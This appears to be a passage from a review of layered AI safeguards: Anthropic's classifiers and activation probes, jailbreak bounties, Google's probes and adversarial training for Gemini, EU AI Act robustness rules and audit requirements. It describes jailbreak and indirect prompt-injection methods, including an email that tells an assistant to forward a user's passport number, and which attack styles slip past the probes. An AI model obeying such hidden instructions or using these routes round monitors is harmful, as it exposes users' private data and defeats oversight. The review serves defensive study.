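However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper mentions this only in a footnote. Cunningham and colleagues' conference version presents the two-stage cascade as the production system, and its abstract reports only that no attack in over 560,000 queries answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Anyone who relied on the bounty result would have thought the system safer than it was. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced what it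 believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower. Anthropic calls the 0.05% rate an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares it with the 0.38-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that rate the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more queries than the two-stage version did.

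### Why a probe helps

A chatbot computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that it processes. A *linear probe* turns these numbers into an estimate of the chance that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(u^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $u$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

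Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the penalty at each token by

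$$\omega_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s)}$$

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty. Confident false alarms get a lot of weight, so training discourages them.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the decision depends on both raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

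Cunningham and colleagues tested this kind of combination on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get weapons-related information. The probe and a small external classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two external classifiers together. Every system refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, so the combination didn't do better simply by blocking more. Most of the pairs in Karne's study failed this kind of comparison.

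To explain the gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The rankings of the probe and the external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers. They conclude that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers.

This is plausible but indirect. The rankings cover all the exchanges, including attacks that both detectors catch easily, but the benefit of a second layer depends on the attacks that the first one misses. The comparison is also with two language models that the same company trained on similar data, so we might expect those two to agree. Karne's mixed results for probes and text classifiers also suggest that the benefit depends on which detectors are paired.

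The 7,000 exchanges were also a fixed collection, not attacks aimed at the probe. Anthropic argues that a chatbot's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. The bounty on the final system let attackers try to manipulate it, but they faced the probe and classifier together, so the bounty doesn't show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to screen because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

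| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

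The probe and the language model have different strengths, which is a reasonable argument for combining them. In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Flash decides the rest. Flash handled about 8% of prompts, and the cascade had a lower overall error than either part alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. However, the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. The overall error also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

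The long prompts are a useful test of conditions missing from training because the probes were trained only on short ones. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens, because the harmless text diluted the score from the harmful part. The selected probe instead scores a prompt by its most suspicious short stretch, and it missed 3%. The better design improved detection under an unforeseen condition without any new training examples.

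Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, though Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. They examined only prompts, so their results don't show whether a probe could catch a harmful reply while the model is generating it.

### Adversarial training in Gemini

Google has also trained Gemini itself on attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that hide instructions in material an AI assistant retrieves. For example, an attacker might send the user an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's passport number. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the assistant reads the instruction and may obey it.

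Shi and colleagues used automated searches to find thousands of hidden instructions that worked, paired them with safe replies, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training included attacks through email but not through calendar events. They then ran new searches against the trained model and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0, which had no such defence.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
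|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search in ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting with a second model's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated attacks that used random tokens, even when they came through the calendar, but barely affected the best ordinary-language attack delivered that way. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, where training a chatbot on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over from text to code.

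When Shi and colleagues reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 on the new model, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say this fixed test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. But adaptive searches can also miss effective attacks. In tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks designed for the defended model did at least as well as reused ones in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight, so a careful tester should try both.

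One of those defences was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved material. Shi and colleagues tested it with and without adversarial training, using the calendar and the branching search.

| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no adversarial training | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did better than either defence alone, but the warning accounted for most of the reduction. Adversarial training reduced the success rate by about 5 percentage points in both columns, and some of that could be due to other differences between the two models. It is also unclear from the paper whether the search started afresh against the combination. If it reused earlier attacks, 6.2% is probably too low. The warning also has a practical drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private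 information with someone they trust.

Unlike the image classifiers in earlier sections, Gemini 2.5 apparently didn't lose much general ability from adversarial training. Shi and colleagues cite its public leaderboard score, which matched those of other top models. A comparison with the same model before this training would be stronger evidence.

### What paid red-teaming can miss

Anthropic and Google tested their own systems and chose the questions, the grading and what to publish. Both reported serious weaknesses, which makes their results more credible, but outsiders can't repeat most of the tests. Outside experts can also test systems differently from bounty hunters. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

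Paid testers are not a random sample of attackers. They work for a limited reward, and Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with only half the detail of an unprotected model's, so testers had little reason to look for anything better. Even for testers like these, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours leaves much uncertainty about how often they would find one. If such discoveries happen at a steady rate, the result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours, or about a week's work for a team of 15.

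Anthropic's bounties also covered only one area of harm, which developers protect unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. We therefore shouldn't assume that the same chatbot resists other harmful requests, such as for help with fraud.

Counting universal jailbreaks leaves out narrower attacks. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic shut them off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Whether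 or not the decision was justified, an attack can have serious consequences without meeting the standard bounty programmes use.

A classifier also has to be switched on and connected properly. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a much larger gap that lasted 11 months. Testers who attack a correctly configured system won't find a gap like that.

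## What standards and expert reviews ask for

Regulators and auditors can check things that red-teaming may miss, such as whether a safeguard was switched on all year. They can also ask a company to show that its defences work before a product goes on sale. Official texts and expert reviews mostly agree that developers should use several kinds of protection, but they give much less guidance on how to tell whether a particular combination is good enough.

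### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Many of its rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. An ordinary spam filter is probably not high-risk.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Here "robustness" means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is narrower than most researchers' usage. Providers may achieve it through redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

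The listed attacks include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This definition is as broad as Gilmer and colleagues', so it covers stickers and image spam as well as tiny pixel changes. It also covers attacks that the model was not trained to resist.

The measures Article 15 requires correspond fairly well to the techniques in a combined defence. Adversarial training and data augmentation help prevent attacks from succeeding, anomaly detectors detect attacks, and retraining is one way to respond. But a provider could have one of each and still have a poor defence. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate or false positive rate, and it doesn't specify how much the attacker in a test should know. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage others to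 develop. It also suggests redundancy, but a second layer adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 15. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

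Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If retraining on a new attack counts as a significant change, some providers might put off updating old defences to keep the exemption.

The same amendment contains a stricter rule for a much narrower problem. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

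An explanatory passage lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. These are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harmful output. The provider must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass them and correct observed or reported misuse.

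This is closer to what the evidence supports than Article 15, because it calls for a result as well as a set of measures. It also treats foreseeable attacks and newly discovered ones differently, much as continual adaptive robustness does. However, it doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

### Why the robustness requirement is hard to test

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that Article 15 sets general objectives without the parameters, metrics or thresholds a provider would need to show compliance. They say anyone who calls a system robust should specify which aspect of its performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what").

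Two medical image classifiers of the same general type show how robustness tests can differ. One group of researchers tested a system that detected kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. Another group trained a system to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. Both groups could report that they had measured robustness, but neither result shows how the system would do on the other test.

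The Act relies on technical standards to fill in such details. A provider that follows an approved *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the law. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU's standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness. It surveys ways to assess neural networks and describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system discussed so far would meet that description. A planned document on adversarial robustness and changes in data may be more useful, but it also covers only neural networks.

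*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both exam grading and medical scans. A fixed list of test attacks would also go out of date, and developers could train their systems on it. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards linked to more specific ones for each field, which would list the changes that systems in that field should withstand. They name metamorphic testing as one way to check this. Providers could also propose new tests and share their experience through a common repository.

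A list of this kind can't include an attack that nobody has thought of. But once one company finds a new attack, a repository could let others train and test on it before attackers target them.

Without agreed tests, a compliance check can easily end up confirming only that certain measures exist. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items on whether the provider has completed robustness test reports and has an alert system for unusual behaviour. An alert system that misses most attacks would get the same tick as one that catches nearly all of them. The checklist also has items that call for a judgement about the context, and assessors would have to rely mainly on these to tell whether the measures are effective.

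### A claim that an auditor can check

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the requirement more definite. It distinguishes a test, which produces a result, from an audit, which judges whether the results support a stated claim. The claim has to identify the system, the conditions it should withstand and the *acceptance criterion*, the result that counts as good enough. The auditor also needs a defined scope, including anything the audit leaves out.

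Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when random noise of a given strength is added to the images. The table lists this next to an invented claim for the combined spam filter from the second section.

| Part of the audit | Image classifier | Combined spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| System | The classifier | The assembled filter, with every layer and threshold |
| Conditions | Random noise at a stated strength | Padding, misspellings, tuned strings and picture spam, from senders who know every layer |
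| Acceptance criterion | A minimum accuracy | At least 85% of each kind of spam caught, and at most 2% of legitimate mail blocked |
| Evidence | Accuracy on noisy test images | New attacks designed against the assembled filter, and legitimate mail that includes newsletters |
| Left out | Blur, fog and changes in lighting | Poisoned training data and mail from hijacked accounts |

The filter in that example fails the claim in the table, which covers senders who know how the filter works. With a fixed mix of spam, it caught 85% of the tuned strings and a larger share of every other kind of spam, and blocked 1.6% of legitimate mail. But when the senders of padded messages switched to pictures with harmless text underneath, it caught only 10% of their messages. The filter would pass a narrower claim about last month's spam, and an auditor could properly approve that claim, though it is much less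 useful.

Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to check that there is enough data for each condition in the claim, and to state how any shortage limits the conclusion. For example, the 85% figure for tuned strings comes from 34 catches in 40 attempts. Even if those 40 were a random sample of such attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 93%.

Several of their other requirements apply directly to combined defences:

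- **Training.** The auditor should confirm by testing that adversarial training made the model more robust, and not assume it because the developer used the method.
- **Data augmentation.** The auditor should check whether changes to the data hide old weaknesses or introduce new ones, as happened when Karne's retrained monitor began to flag harmless rewordings.
- **Output checks.** The auditor should compare the system's behaviour with and without them.
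- **Interactions.** The auditor should look for failures that arise between components, and state which interactions nobody tested.
- **Reassessment.** The provider should have the claim checked again after important changes to the system, and after someone discovers a new method of attack.

The auditor's access also limits what an audit can establish. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't run an attack that uses full knowledge of the model. Access to logs and deployment records might have revealed the 11-month gap in Anthropic's contractor filters. If a defence includes a guard model from another company, the audit should consider what happens when the supplier changes that model.

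Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 people to rate them, and added one more after reading the comments. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. Requirements for training-time defences had the second-lowest support, at 73%, and some respondents stressed that having a defence doesn't show that a system is robust.

The survey is weak evidence that such audits would work. About four in five respondents had three years of experience or less in assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in that work specifically. Nobody has yet tested in real audits whether the requirements help expose a bad defence. But the central idea doesn't depend on the survey. If the feature squeezing paper had been required to state what the attacker was assumed to know, its claim would have covered only fixed attacks.

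### GuardAI's defences for cameras and lidar

GuardAI is a three-year EU-funded project on AI that runs on devices such as self-driving cars and drones. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), which the project finished in January, describes the first version of GuardAI's defences.

The project is developing four kinds of protection:

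- **Cleaning the input.** One group of methods tries to remove attacks from camera images before the main model uses them. Another does the same for lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A further method tries to recover from visible patches, such as stickers.
- **Consistency checks.** The system compares the results of two tasks on the same scene, finding objects and labelling regions of the image. This is similar to a metamorphic relation, except that the task changes and the image doesn't. Other methods use an infrared camera as a fallback, or compare views from the ground with satellite images.
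- **Anomaly detection.** Separate components look for intrusions, unusual network traffic and signs that a model is unsure of its answer.
- **Choosing between defences.** The plan is to select protections according to the situation the vehicle is in.

The project also uses data augmentation to help detect attacks, which makes it one of the broader combinations in development. It covers visible attacks, which most of the experiments on complete combinations left out. Its layers may also miss different attacks, because a printed patch can change a camera's image without much changing the distances that lidar measures, whereas two text classifiers process the same words. This remains a hypothesis until someone measures how much the layers' misses overlap, and an attacker may find an object that fools both sensors.

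The measurements so far are early baselines for the separate components. Pikoulis and colleagues list "significantly improved robustness" for cameras and lidar among the outcomes, but they leave combining the components and validating them in more realistic conditions to later stages. The results therefore can't show how well the components work together. The next stage could show this if the team attacks the assembled system and then removes each component in turn. The team should also report how often the system raises false alarms, since a car that stops for no reason can be dangerous too.

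### Several defences for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so an attack can affect more than a single answer. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), divide an agent into perception, reasoning and action layers. A mistake in perception can spread to the agent's plans and then to its actions. After reviewing 78 studies, they conclude that no single defence makes an agent robust at all three layers.

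This is plausible, since cleaning an image does nothing about a malicious instruction in a document, but the direct evidence is thin. The paper's own experiments used two standard attacks on two image classifiers, one of them for handwritten digits, to illustrate known behaviour. The paper describes its analysis of the higher layers as a conceptual risk assessment where experimental evidence is limited. Its literature search dates from early 2025, before much of the current research on agents.

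Even if Radanliev and colleagues are right that developers should look beyond a single defence, several defences together might not be enough. A developer might add three defences for an agent's perception and none for its actions, or add defences that interfere with each other. The paper gives developers a good reason to combine defences, but it doesn't offer a tested set. Google's work on Gemini comes closer to such a test, because its researchers attacked an assistant that had both adversarial training and a warning, though they only used instructions hidden in calendar events.
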